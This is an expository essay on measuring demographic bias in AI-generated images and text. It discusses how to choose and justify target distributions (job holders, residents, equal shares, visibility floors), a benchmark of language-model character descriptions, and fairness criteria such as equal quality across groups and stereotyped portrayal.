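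White men made up 85% of the images, although only 44.3% of American financial managers are men of any race. The model had reversed the workforce's gender skew, so the experiment shows the influence of a large error.

Another of their experiments supports the case for accuracy. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, and showed them an algorithm's answer after each estimate. With an algorithm that was always correct, the participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their estimates rose by about two points. Copying can't explain either result, because people answered before they saw the algorithm's response. Estimating a share of dots is a little like estimating the share of women in a workforce, so accurate pictures might improve those estimates too.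 But people may use a correct belief about the workforce to make a bad hiring decision, a risk the dot experiment didn't involve.

In a third experiment, a small bias had an effect even without amplification. People judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad overall, and leaned slightly towards "more sad" although the sets were balanced. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this lean, and new participants who worked with it became more biased. Participants who saw other people's answers, which had only the original slight lean, showed no detectable change. But when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants' "more sad" responses rose from 49.0% to 54.6% over the session. Those answers resembled the human data but did not match the truth, so they are most comparable to the output of a model that reproduces the skew of its training images.

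*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports randomised trials in which inclusive sets of AI-generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases and non-inclusive sets increased them. But an inclusive set isn't necessarily accurate. Accurate pictures of an occupation with very few women, such as firefighting, might well count as non-inclusive.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see images of the same familiar job with accurate, exaggerated or equal gender shares, then measure their estimates and their hiring choices separately. Suitable images already exist. According to *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, men are 73.2% of the chief executives of American hospitals, but were 68% of those in Google's Imagen pictures, 96% in Midjourney's and 100% in DALL-E's. The difference for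 Imagen wasn't statistically significant in a batch of 100 images, though at 5.2 points it slightly exceeds a five-point tolerance.

### When outputs influence the reference

Comparing outputs with labour statistics treats the workforce as independent of the model. If pictures affect whom employers hire or which careers people pursue, the model's outputs partly shape the statistics used to evaluate it. Vlasceanu and Amodio propose such a cycle, in which social inequality shapes search results, which then lead users to make decisions that preserve the inequality. In 37 countries, and again in 52, they found that searches for "person" returned more men where an international index recorded more gender inequality. This correlation fits the first half of the cycle, though something else could cause both the inequality and the search results. Their hiring experiment fits the second half, but it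 involved unfamiliar jobs and imaginary vacancies, and didn't track actual employment.

A simple calculation shows what such an influence would do to a match. Suppose women hold 33% of the jobs in an occupation and a tenth of the jobs change hands each year. Without any influence from pictures, half of the new appointments would go to women. Now let pictures have a 20% weight in those decisions, so that if *q* is the share of women in the outputs, their share of new appointments is

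*h* = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × *q*

After ten years, the workforce would look like this:

| Share of women in the outputs | Women in the workforce after ten years |
|---|---|
| 50% every year | 44.1% |
| Matches the workforce every year | 42.6% |
| Stays at the original 33% | 41.9% |
| 5% every year | 38.2% |

Without any influence from pictures, the figure would also be 44.1%. The model that matches every year would pass every audit, but women's share of the workforce would be 1.5 points lower than otherwise. The outputs slow the change by repeating the recent past, and they would equally slow a decline in women's share. Matching still does less damage than amplification.

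The 20% weight is invented, and the real one could be close to zero. With a weight of 7%, which Kay and colleagues found for estimates rather than hiring, the matched model would hold the share back by only half a point. An evaluator can't measure the effect by comparing outputs with the workforce, because the gap is zero every year whatever the weight.

Outputs can reach training data more directly, because people post generated pictures online and developers collect pictures from the web. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that image models are biased partly because they learn from public images on sites such as Google and Wikipedia. If those collections come to include many generated pictures, comparing outputs with training data will become less informative. In the earlier example of Stable Diffusion's engineers, women were 25% of the training images and 10% of the outputs, a gap of 15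 points. If the next training set were half those outputs and half pictures like the original ones, women's share of it would fall to 17.5%, and a new model that still drew 10% women would appear to amplify the skew by only 7.5 points.

An evaluator can avoid this by keeping an older collection of human-made pictures as a fixed reference. Labour statistics have no such remedy, because nobody can observe what the workforce would have been if people had never seen the pictures.

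## Choosing and justifying a target distribution

Developers can already steer a generative model towards many mixes of people, so they have to decide which mix to aim for. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) steered Stable Diffusion by choosing a gender at random for each image and pushing the image towards it. With even odds, about half of the generated firefighters are women, but a user can just as easily set the odds to 70/30.

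Work on making generative models fairer often takes the target distribution as given. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) counted a generator as fairer the closer its outputs came to a reference dataset chosen in advance, although they accepted that an unbiased dataset may not exist. The method in *FairGen* (2025) can aim for any distribution that someone considers fair, and the paper leaves the definition of a fair distribution outside its scope. Engineers can reasonably leave the choice of target to others, but someone still has to make it.

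### Five candidates

Women are 8% of American firefighters. For pictures of "a firefighter in the United States", the main candidates are:

| Target | Women among the pictures |
|---|---|
| Shares of current job holders | 8% |
| Shares of the resident population | 49.8% |
| Equal shares for each category | 50% |
| Temporary over-representation | More than a chosen baseline, by a chosen amount |
| Minimum visibility | At least a chosen floor, such as 20% |

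Many audits of occupations use the demographics of current job holders as the target. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) lists several, including comparisons of generated pharmacists with real Australian ones. This target matches both the job and the country named in the prompt. The main objection is that schooling, hiring and sometimes discrimination help determine who holds a job, so an evaluator who adopts this target requires generated people to reproduce the effects of those processes.

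Zheng and colleagues defend using the resident population as the target, arguing that an invented firefighter could be anyone who lives in the country. This target doesn't depend on past hiring, but small groups almost disappear. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.2% of US residents, so a batch of 30 characters drawn in proportion to the population would include at least one of them less than 6% of the time. If the prompt is just "a firefighter", an evaluator also has to choose whether to use the population of the user's country, the whole world or some other place.

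### Equal shares and how people draw the categories

Friedrich and colleagues counted an occupation as fairly depicted if women made up 46% to 54% of the images. A target of equal shares requires no census data, so an evaluator can apply it to prompts like "a smiling person". It also doesn't give a group a smaller share because the group was excluded in the past.

Friedrich and colleagues derive the 50% figure from statistical parity, a rule that gives members of different groups the same chance of having a given label:

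P(firefighter | woman) = P(firefighter | man)

By Bayes' theorem, this implies only that women make up the same share of the firefighters as of the whole dataset. That share is 50% if half the people in the dataset are women. If the dataset had the same racial make-up as the United States, parity would make 57.8% of the firefighters non-Hispanic white, whereas equal shares for the eight census categories would make it 12.5%. Parity therefore supports equal shares only when the groups are equally large in the dataset.

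Equal shares also depend on how the categories are drawn. Suppose a country has two groups of the same size, so each has a target of 1/2. If the census office splits one group in half, there are three categories with targets of 1/3 each, and the divided group's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Each of its members then has twice the weight of each member of the other group, although the population hasn't changed. With population shares, the two new categories get 1/4 each, so the divided group's total stays at 1/2.

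In the sources that Zheng and colleagues use, England and Wales have five ethnic categories, the United States has eight and Canada has thirteen. Equal shares would therefore make 20% of English and Welsh characters white, 12.5% of American characters non-Hispanic white, and 7.7% of Canadian characters "not a visible minority". The actual population shares are 82%, 58% and 73%. Even for gender, adding a non-binary category would cut women's target from 50% to 33%. A defender of equal shares could reply that some categories matter more than others, for example because viewers notice them. That may be true, but the defender would then have to justify the choice of categories as well as the equal shares.

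### Over-representation and visibility floors

Friedrich and colleagues don't think equal shares are always the goal. They write that temporarily over-representing a group, for example in advertisements, "can be desired" because it draws attention to discrimination, and they hope such pictures will encourage young people to enter jobs where their gender is rare. They say they are not arguing for any particular proportion. Hacker and colleagues (2025), quoted by Richter and colleagues, write that we "can, and should, ask for more diversity" than current models often offer, but leave open which fairness measure to use. Richter and colleagues suggest that this might imply some kind of affirmative action. Asking for more diversity need not imply that, because many image models show even fewer women in male-dominated jobs than labour statistics do, and matching the statistics would make those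 models more diverse.

Richter and colleagues mention two philosophical defences of affirmative action. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that it compensates people for exclusion, and Thomas Nagel argued that it serves the common good. The compensation argument doesn't apply well to pictures, because a picture of an invented female firefighter doesn't give a job to the women fire departments turned away. The common-good argument applies better, but only if the pictures change what people believe or do. In Kay and colleagues' experiment with search results, raising the share of women by 20 points would have shifted viewers' estimates by only about 1.4 points.

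Over-representation is also a family of targets and not a single one, as Zheng and colleagues point out. One version multiplies each group's population share *P*(*a*) by a weight *w*ₐ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

*T*(*a*) = *w*ₐ*P*(*a*) / Σ *w*ᵦ*P*(*b*)

If everyone else has a weight of 1, a weight of 2 raises a group's share from 10% to 18%, and a weight of 3.9 raises it to 30%. Wanting to make the group more visible isn't a reason to choose one weight over the other. An advocate has to say which groups' shares should rise, by how much, and which groups' shares should fall, and if the measure is temporary, what would end it. Giving every minority extra weight isn't justified, because a small group may face no disadvantage while a large one faces a great deal.

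Telling a model to be diverse without giving it a number can produce extreme results. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, such an instruction raised the share of women in Grok-2's images of chief executives from 0% to 100%, and cut the share of white people in Imagen 4's from 100% to 0%. Each condition had only ten images, but chance can't plausibly explain changes that large. The researchers call this overcorrection, which assumes some idea of the correct share, but they don't state one.

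A more modest target is a visibility floor, a minimum share for each group. Sadeghiani (2025) examined 444 images of 37 occupations from three generators and found nobody with a visible disability and almost no Black people. It seems possible to object to such absences without knowing what each group's exact share should be. A floor makes this objection precise, and it also helps small groups that would rarely appear if images matched population shares. With a floor of 5%, a group would appear at least once in 79% of batches of 30 images.

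However, a floor doesn't determine the rest of the distribution. Suppose every US racial category must have at least 5%. Four of the eight fall short, and together they need another 14.5 percentage points. If these points come from the other four categories in proportion to their size, non-Hispanic white people, the largest category, have 48.9% of the outputs. If the points all come from that category, its share is 43.3%. The result again depends on the choice of categories, since a group that the census splits in two receives two floors.

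### Zheng and colleagues' four commitments

Zheng and colleagues argue that to turn population data into a target, an evaluator has to make and defend four choices, which they call commitments. An evaluator who cannot defend one of these choices should stop rather than use a default.

The evaluator begins by stating what the model distributes, for what use, and what counts as one unit. According to Zheng and colleagues, a model that invents a chief executive distributes the possibility of appearing as someone in that role, not an actual job. They declare the use to be ordinary depiction of the contemporary world, as opposed to historical reconstruction, material for a particular audience or simulation of a workforce. Each invented character counts as one unit.

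Next, the evaluator decides whose representation counts. They name a population, define who belongs to it, and explain why it matters for the declared use whether its members appear. Having accurate data about a population doesn't explain why it matters. Zheng and colleagues accept residents of the place in the prompt as the relevant population and reject current holders of the job.

The evaluator must then divide the weight among the members of that population. Zheng and colleagues give everyone the same weight unless someone defends a relevant difference, a presumption for which they cite the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Stefan Gosepath. If *N*ₐ of a country's *N* residents belong to group *a*, then

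*T*(*a*) = *N*ₐ / *N*

The formula doesn't include the job, so a country has the same target for nurses, engineers and chief executives. Giving each category, rather than each person, the same weight would produce equal shares.

Finally, the evaluator chooses the data. A census only approximates the population whose representation matters, because it may miss some people. Several of the surveys of sexual orientation that Zheng and colleagues use cover only adults or people over 16. These gaps make the numbers less accurate, but they don't show that the evaluator chose the wrong population.

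### The case for residents over job holders

Zheng and colleagues use the place in the phrase "a CEO in the United States", and not the job, to choose the target population. This may seem arbitrary, but in their view the place identifies the society that the character belongs to, while the job describes what the character does there. They also assume that, in ordinary depiction, it matters whether members of that society appear, so anyone who treats a group of residents as incompatible with a role needs a justification. Job holders are a narrower population, which people enter only by getting the job, and an evaluator who uses each group's share of job holders as the target is committed to reproducing the outcome of the labour market. Zheng and colleagues would accept this for someone whose stated aim is to depict the workforce.

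Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their premise doesn't follow from the words of the prompt, and that residence has a political history, since borders and immigration law help decide who lives in a country. The workforce therefore can't be ruled out as a target just because social forces shaped it, since that would rule out the resident population too. The choice of target depends mostly on the declared use. Someone who thinks that "a CEO" ordinarily means a typical current CEO can declare that use, follow the same four steps and arrive at 33% women. Zheng and colleagues concede that people could choose a use to suit the result they want, though others can then challenge the choice.

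So the disagreement is partly about what people want from an open prompt. Zheng and colleagues stipulate an answer, but some evidence goes against it. The US participants in Richter and colleagues' survey mostly preferred images that reflected what they believed the real shares to be.

Using the same target for every job also causes problems. In the American data, 64% of residents are Christian and 1.7% are Jewish, so applying these shares to "a rabbi" would make most rabbis Christian. Zheng and colleagues can answer that a rabbi's religion is part of the job, which is an obvious reason to depart from equal weights. Age is harder for them. The prompt "a surgeon" doesn't mention age, but nobody wants children to be as common among surgeons as they are among residents. The natural reason to leave children out is that they can't do the job, but this changes the target population from all residents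 to people who could do the job.

For gender, the replacement may change little. If "people who could be surgeons" means all adults who could have trained as surgeons, about half are women. If it means only those who have already qualified, the target depends on who went to medical school, so it again reflects the causes of unequal shares. Zheng and colleagues say that a target based on qualified or potential job holders would need its own defence, but they don't offer one.

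Zheng and colleagues also list citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language and the people who will use the system as possible populations. If a British teacher requests a story set in Nigeria for her class, one could argue for matching either Nigerian residents or the pupils. Zheng and colleagues leave most of these alternatives undecided. Their argument shows that using the shares of current job holders needs a justification. It makes a weaker case for residents as the default, because that depends on a premise about use that a reasonable person could reject.

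### From a score to a fairness claim

Suppose an evaluator accepts the resident population as the target and measures how far a model's outputs are from it. According to Zheng and colleagues, she needs two more premises to call the model unfair. The first, mentioned earlier, is that outputs closer to a justified target are fairer, which someone who favours a visibility floor would reject. The second is that her measured score is close to the model's true distance from the target.

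It may not be, for three reasons. Let *Q̂* be the shares in her sample and *Q* the model's long-run shares. Let *T̂* be the target she computes from census data, *T* the same target with perfect data, and *T*† the target that would survive every possible argument, if there is exactly one. For a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality,

|*d*(*Q̂*, *T̂*) − *d*(*Q*, *T*†)| ≤ *d*(*Q̂*, *Q*) + *d*(*T̂*, *T*) + *d*(*T*, *T*†)

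Sampling more outputs reduces *d*(*Q̂*, *Q*) and better population data reduce *d*(*T̂*, *T*), but only a better argument for the choice of target can reduce *d*(*T*, *T*†). If several targets remain defensible, Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting how much the score varies between them. For chief executives, if both 33.0% and 49.8% remain defensible, a model's distance from the right target could be uncertain by up to 16.8 percentage points, even after a million outputs.

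### The benchmark

To see how much the choice matters in practice, Zheng and colleagues built AP-Bench, a benchmark of 51,840 outputs from six language models. Each model wrote short stories and character descriptions about six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner) in 12 places. Half of the prompts left demographic attributes open, and the other half required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without saying what they should be. Each model answered each prompt 30 times.

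The main scores come from prompts that required models to state the attributes, because models rarely mentioned race, religion or sexual orientation otherwise. Each score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1, over those three attributes, excluding gender. A "cell" is one combination of attribute, place, role and format.

| Model | Divergence from residents | Divergence from equal shares | Change in total | Average change per cell, in either direction |
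|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | −0.046 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | −0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.069 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | −0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | −0.041 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | −0.070 | 0.333 |

The divergences from the resident population, 0.508 to 0.606, are very large. A model that matched that population perfectly would score at most about 0.033 by chance. Measured by total variation distance, 64% to 72% of the outputs in an average cell would have to change category to match it.

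Changing the target from residents to equal shares lowers every model's total by 0.04 to 0.07. This small difference is misleading because much larger increases and decreases in individual cells partly cancel out. A cell's score changes by 0.279 to 0.355 on average. If an evaluator passes every cell with a divergence below 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the new target changes the verdict for 12.8% to 40.0% of cells, depending on the model and the tolerance. The model farthest from the target also changes, from Qwen3.7-Max to Claude Sonnet 5.

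Sexual orientation accounts for much of the total. Its divergence from the resident population is 0.776 to 0.933, compared with 0.380 to 0.599 for race and 0.231 to 0.344 for religion. Since at least 94% of people in each reference population are heterosexual, divergences this large are possible only if most of the characters were not heterosexual. The instruction may be partly responsible, because a model required to state a character's sexual orientation may choose one that seems worth mentioning. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that asking for all four attributes together produced different answers from asking for one at a time. They warn against reading the main scores as a measure of what models do without such instructions.

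For gender, they could use prompts without such instructions. On American stories, all six models' gender distributions were slightly farther from that of current job holders than from that of residents, by 0.030 to 0.061. This difference doesn't favour either target, and the main scores don't show that residents are the right population. The benchmark's contribution is to show that more data can't replace an argument for the choice of target.

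### Declaring a target without defending it

People who can't agree on a target could still say which one they are using. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) propose a system in which the user picks a target, such as equal shares or national statistics, before generating any images. A language model looks up the figures, records its sources and a confidence score, and rewrites the prompt for each group. If the target for doctors is 20% Asian and the user wants 50 images, ten of the prompts ask for an Asian doctor. Nizam and Davis claim only to make the choice of target open to inspection, not to determine which target is correct.

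They measured skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). For prestigious jobs, one image generator gave 69% of people type II skin and fewer than 2% type V or VI. With equal shares as the target, these figures became 27% and 30%. Having an explicit target also showed that two earlier methods for diversifying images, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, ended up farther from equal shares than the unmodified model. EntiGen gave 77% to 93% of people dark skin, depending on the prestige of the job, when the target was a third.

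This openness is valuable because critics can see what to dispute. But a close fit to a declared target shows only that the system produced the distribution someone specified. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis declared a target of 80% Black people for prestigious jobs, and 86% of the resulting images showed the darkest skin type. A user could declare an all-white target in the same way, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could misuse the system to exclude groups.

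The system also needs defaults, and setting them requires the judgements that it is supposed to leave to users. When it finds no reliable statistics, it gives each of the six skin types an equal share. This is as much a choice as any other target, though Nizam and Davis call it "demographically neutral". For "a person suspected of a crime", arrest data exist, but Nizam and Davis decline to use them because the figures reflect policing. That is a good reason, but declaring a target is meant to make such a defence unnecessary. Letting users choose works best for a person making pictures for herself. Most people will probably never change the setting, so whoever sets the default chooses the target for them.

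### Talking animals

Some prompts have no official statistics. Researchers at the University of Washington asked six language models to continue a children's story in which one of seven animals, such as a bear, cat or mouse, says it must go somewhere, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). Of the 23,800 animals in the responses, 41% were male, 2% were female, and 57% were neutral or had no stated gender. Cats were female most often, at 7%.

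Some generated characters, such as talking bears, have no real-world population to match. The sex ratio of real bears seems irrelevant, since a bear in a story who talks and runs errands stands in for a person. The closest available reference is existing fiction. In 300 popular children's books, most of the common kinds of animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. When 1,300 people continued similar stories, their animals were even more often male. Using either source as the target would require models to preserve human authors' habit of making animals male.

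The other possible targets still apply. Equal shares would require as many female animals as male ones, and one could also argue for matching the audience, about half of whom are girls. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies use neutral characters to avoid gender bias, which raises the question of whether to count those characters. For the model Olmo 3, 12% of the animals were male and 85% neutral, which leaves about 3% female. Roughly a fifth of its gendered animals were therefore female, compared with about 5% across all six models. But only about 3% of all its animals were female, compared with 2% across the six models, so a girl looking for a female character would hardly be more likely to find one with Olmo.

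We can still judge the models despite this uncertainty, because 2% female against 41% male is far from both equal shares and the make-up of the audience, and would fail any visibility floor above 2%. The models also don't match the books, in which cats, ducks and birds were female slightly more often than male.

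## Fairness criteria beyond group shares

Suppose developers agree that a third of the chief executives a model depicts should be women, and the model meets that target. It could still give all the women the same face, or show them smiling while the men look stern, because a target distribution only sets how many members of each group appear. Researchers have proposed further criteria, some of which come from work on decisions about real people.

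### Criteria for decisions about people

Most formal work on fairness in machine learning concerns decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Let *A* be an applicant's group, *Y* the true outcome (1 if she would repay, 0 if not), *S* a score that estimates her chance of repaying, and *Ŷ* the bank's decision (1 for approval). Three criteria are common:

- **Statistical parity:** the bank approves the same proportion of every group, so P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is the same for all *a*.
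- **Equalised odds:** the bank approves the same proportion of every group among people who would repay, and also among people who wouldn't, so P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) is the same for all *a*.
- **Calibration:** of the people with a given score, the same proportion of every group would repay, so P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s* for all *a*.

These criteria all require people who exist before the decision. A chief executive invented by a model has no gender until the model assigns one. There is also no true outcome *Y*, so equalised odds and calibration, which both depend on *Y*, can't be applied. No one is entitled to the role either. A creditworthy woman has grounds for complaint if a bank refuses her a loan, but no particular woman loses anything when a model draws the chief executive as a man.

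Statistical parity only requires the outputs to match some pool of candidates, as with the generated firefighters. It seems easier to transfer because it doesn't involve *Y*, but someone still has to choose the target pool, which could be US residents or current chief executives.

The criteria do apply when a language model assesses real people, such as by ranking job applications, but each group's share of the characters in its stories is poor evidence about such decisions. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that ten language models wrote about far more women than men. But it also cites an experiment by Nghiem and colleagues (2024), in which language models chose the best candidates for 40 occupations from lists of names and preferred the names of white men.

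*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that satisfying even one nontrivial criterion of this kind is intractable for a general-purpose language model, because each combination of population and use has its own requirements. A product that combines several fair models can also still be unfair. This argues against certifying a model as fair for every population and use, but an employer can still test how a model ranks applications for one job.

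A fairness criterion can also keep the form of statistical parity but require a different quantity to be equal across groups. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model meets the paper's criterion if the average score is nearly the same for every social group. A similar idea works for invented people, because an evaluator can assess how well a model depicts each group without assuming that anyone is entitled to appear.

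### Equal quality for each group

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, define three criteria for generative models. Let *p*(*a*) be group *a*'s share of the real data and *q*(*a*) its share of the outputs. Let *D*(*a*) be the divergence between the real and generated members of the group, which is zero if the model reproduces the variety of real members perfectly. With a tolerance of *δ*, the criteria are:

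- **Equal shares:** |*q*(*a*) − *q*(*b*)| ≤ *δ* for every two groups *a* and *b*.
- **Matching shares:** |*q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)| ≤ *δ* for every group.
- **Equal quality:** |*D*(*a*) − *D*(*b*)| ≤ *δ* for every two groups.

They call these equalized generative odds, matching generative odds and equalized generative treatment. Unlike equalised odds, none of them refers to a true outcome, even though two have "odds" in their names. Teo and colleagues observe that researchers working on fair generative models mostly use equal representation, although some use equal quality.

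Vérine and colleagues prove that a model can have equal and matching shares while it depicts one group much worse than the others. The proof depends on a simple fact about the divergences they use. When the shares match, the overall divergence is the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by their shares:

*D*(overall) = Σ *q*(*a*)*D*(*a*)

For two groups of equal size, any overall divergence *ε*, and any gap *γ* smaller than *ε*, a model can have a divergence of *ε* + *γ*/2 for one group and *ε* − *γ*/2 for the other. Each group can still make up half of the outputs, as in the data, and the average divergence is still *ε*. An evaluator who looked only at the shares and the overall quality couldn't distinguish this model from one that treats the groups alike.

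Their illustration represents each person by a single number, negative for one group and positive for the other. The real data form two humps of equal size, centred on −0.5 and 0.5. The model has to use a single bell curve, rescaled on each side of zero so that each group gets exactly half of the outputs. The measure of fit is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. Several of the possible curves have an overall divergence of 1. One of them fits both groups about equally well. Others fit one group almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.02, but have almost no overlap with the real data for the other group, with a divergence of 1.98.

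The formula for the average limits each group's divergence to *D*(overall) / *q*(*a*), although Vérine and colleagues describe the possible disparity as arbitrarily large. With two groups of equal size, the worse one can have at most twice the overall divergence, so good overall quality offers both some protection. Matching shares and a good overall score guarantee the least for the smallest groups. A group that makes up 2% of the outputs can have up to 50 times the overall divergence.

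### Tests on faces and biographies

Vérine and colleagues measured quality using precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of generated examples that fall within the range of real ones, so blurry or distorted faces lower it. Recall is the proportion of real examples that fall within the range of generated ones, so it drops if a model keeps producing similar faces. They first built two artificial sets of generated faces with the same shares of men and women, adding noise and duplicates to both groups in one set and only to the images of men in the other.

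| | Both groups degraded | Only men degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Overall precision | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Overall recall | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Men's precision | 74.0% | 66.5% |
| Women's precision | 71.9% | 95.9% |
| Men's recall | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| Women's recall | 45.0% | 91.2% |

The overall scores are nearly the same, although the men in the second set are noisy and repetitive.

Real generators also had gaps, though much smaller ones. Two face generators, whose outputs were filtered to give the right shares, differed between men and women by up to 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall. Language models that wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies had gaps of up to 25.4 points in precision and 15.1 in recall. For the smallest of them, a version of Llama 3.2, precision was 55.7% for men and 76.9% for women, while recall was 77.0% for men and 65.6% for women. Its biographies of women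 looked more realistic than its biographies of men but covered a narrower range of lives. Across all the experiments, the distance between a model's shares and their target had almost no relation to the gap in quality.

In one face generator, precision (realism) was 2.0 points higher for women and recall (variety) was 4.2 points higher for men. Which sex the model performs worse for depends on whether realism or variety matters more. If an evaluator adds the two scores, the differences partly offset each other and the gap is only 2.2 points.

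### The cost of equal quality

Vérine and colleagues tried to equalise quality by training on the worst case. At each step, the method checks which group the model currently reproduces worse and adjusts the model to do better on that group. With the shares matched, this nearly closed the gaps in the face generator:

| | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.2% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
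| Recall | 91.7% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 86.4% |

The gap in recall fell from 4.2 points to 0.2, but only because men's recall dropped by 5.1 points while women's dropped by 1.1. Vérine and colleagues call the result a redistribution of errors, but recall improved for neither group. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to any rule that only compares groups with each other, since a model that drew everyone equally badly would still satisfy a requirement of equal quality.

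When one group is harder to model than another, requiring equal divergences raises the lowest overall divergence a model can reach. Suppose the best available models could reach a divergence of 0.1 for one group and 0.3 for the other, and the groups are the same size. A model that did its best for each would have an overall divergence of 0.2. If the divergences must be equal, the overall divergence can't be below 0.3, because the model can't do better than that for the harder group and must match it for the easier one. Vérine and colleagues prove this in general, with a small allowance for the tolerance.

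The drawback is not always so visible. In the Llama model, the same training raised women's recall from 65.6% to 69.4% and left men's almost unchanged. Precision fell slightly for both, and the gap in precision was still 19.6 points. Equalising a model's training errors between groups isn't enough, either. Giving the face generator each person's gender during training almost eliminated the difference in training error, but widened the gap in recall from 4.2 points to 6.8.

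### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

High quality by these measures doesn't rule out an objectionable portrayal, because a realistic picture can still be a stereotype. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, treat a language model's outputs as acts that people perform with words, such as requesting or insulting. They distinguish three kinds of act that cause representational harm:

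- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike other people, and makes some characteristic a mark of really belonging. Their example is the claim that gay men aren't very masculine.
- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by presenting it as different, without making the characteristic a mark of belonging. Their example is the claim that bisexual people are "messed up".
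- **Erasure** disempowers a group by ignoring differences that matter socially, as when someone denies that bisexuality exists.

Stereotypes and demeaning language can sound positive. The idea of a "model minority" is a flattering stereotype, and Corvi and colleagues class praise for a group's bravery in the face of adversity as demeaning if it reduces people to that one trait. An evaluator who searched only for negative language would miss both.

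Corvi and colleagues hold that representational harm consists in entrenching a hierarchy of social groups. In their view, it occurs as soon as the model produces the output, and later changes in people's beliefs are additional effects. Chien and Danks (2024), whose account they discuss, locate the harm in changes to people's psychological states. If the harm is psychological, an evaluator needs experiments on viewers, and the results of these so far are mixed. If entrenchment is enough, the outputs themselves can be sufficient evidence, though it is hard to see how a story that nobody reads could entrench anything.

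Corvi and colleagues limit their account to language and to individual outputs, but many of the portrayals that worry researchers are patterns across outputs. There is nothing wrong with one picture of a smiling nurse, and a single picture of a man without a wheelchair doesn't erase disabled people. Erasure is particularly hard to find by examining outputs one at a time, because it often consists of what is missing from all of them.

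### Smiles, tilted heads and smaller faces

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) separates representational bias (how many women appear) from presentational bias (how they look). The study covered 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of 153 occupations. The model showed too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. It also showed more women than men smiling with their heads pitched downward, especially in female-dominated jobs. Both biases were stronger than in Google Images.

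DALL-E 2 got both the shares and the portrayal wrong, but correcting the shares might not correct the portrayal. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that in pictures of people at work by Ideogram, another image generator, 74.5% of the women were smiling, compared with 33.3% of the men. The published rates imply that Ideogram's overall shares were nearly equal, with women making up about 53% of the people it drew.

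A more controlled test fixes the shares of men and women so that they can't affect the results. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman". Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's filled 10%. Women's heads tilted sideways by 7.7 degrees and men's by 5.6. Among people who were smiling, women smiled more broadly. Earlier research links smaller faces, tilted heads and broader smiles to lower status or dominance, and faces that take up more of a picture tend to look more competent.

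The differences in how men and women were portrayed varied by model. Stable Diffusion showed men's and women's faces at the same size. In Midjourney's images, men's and women's heads were tilted about equally, and almost nobody smiled. This suggests that training on existing pictures does not inevitably produce such differences.

Weinmann and colleagues also asked for "a person" and "a competent person", with 64 images per model for each prompt:

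| Share of women | "Person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4% | 28.1% |
| Midjourney | 84.4% | 42.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 87.5% | 0% |

DALL-E's share of women for "a person" is within two points of women's share of US residents, although with so few images the true figure could be about 12 points higher or lower. An evaluator who checked only that prompt would have missed the link between competence and men. Adding "warm" instead of "competent" did not significantly change the share. No official survey counts competent people, so the second column has no statistic to match.

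A model could match the labour statistics for every job and still portray women and men in stereotyped roles outside work. Girrbach and colleagues extended their audit beyond occupations to everyday activities, objects and settings, using 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender. In about 2.3 million images, the models mostly placed women in scenes of care and human contact, and men in technical or physical work. They also reproduced traditional household roles.

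Generated text can also be biased in ways that group shares don't measure. Wan and colleagues (2023), cited by Chen and colleagues, studied recommendation letters written by ChatGPT and another language model, Alpaca. The letters often described women as kind or great to work with, and men as experts or standouts in their field. There is no gender share to correct here because the user has already specified the candidate's gender.

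### More women in the same order

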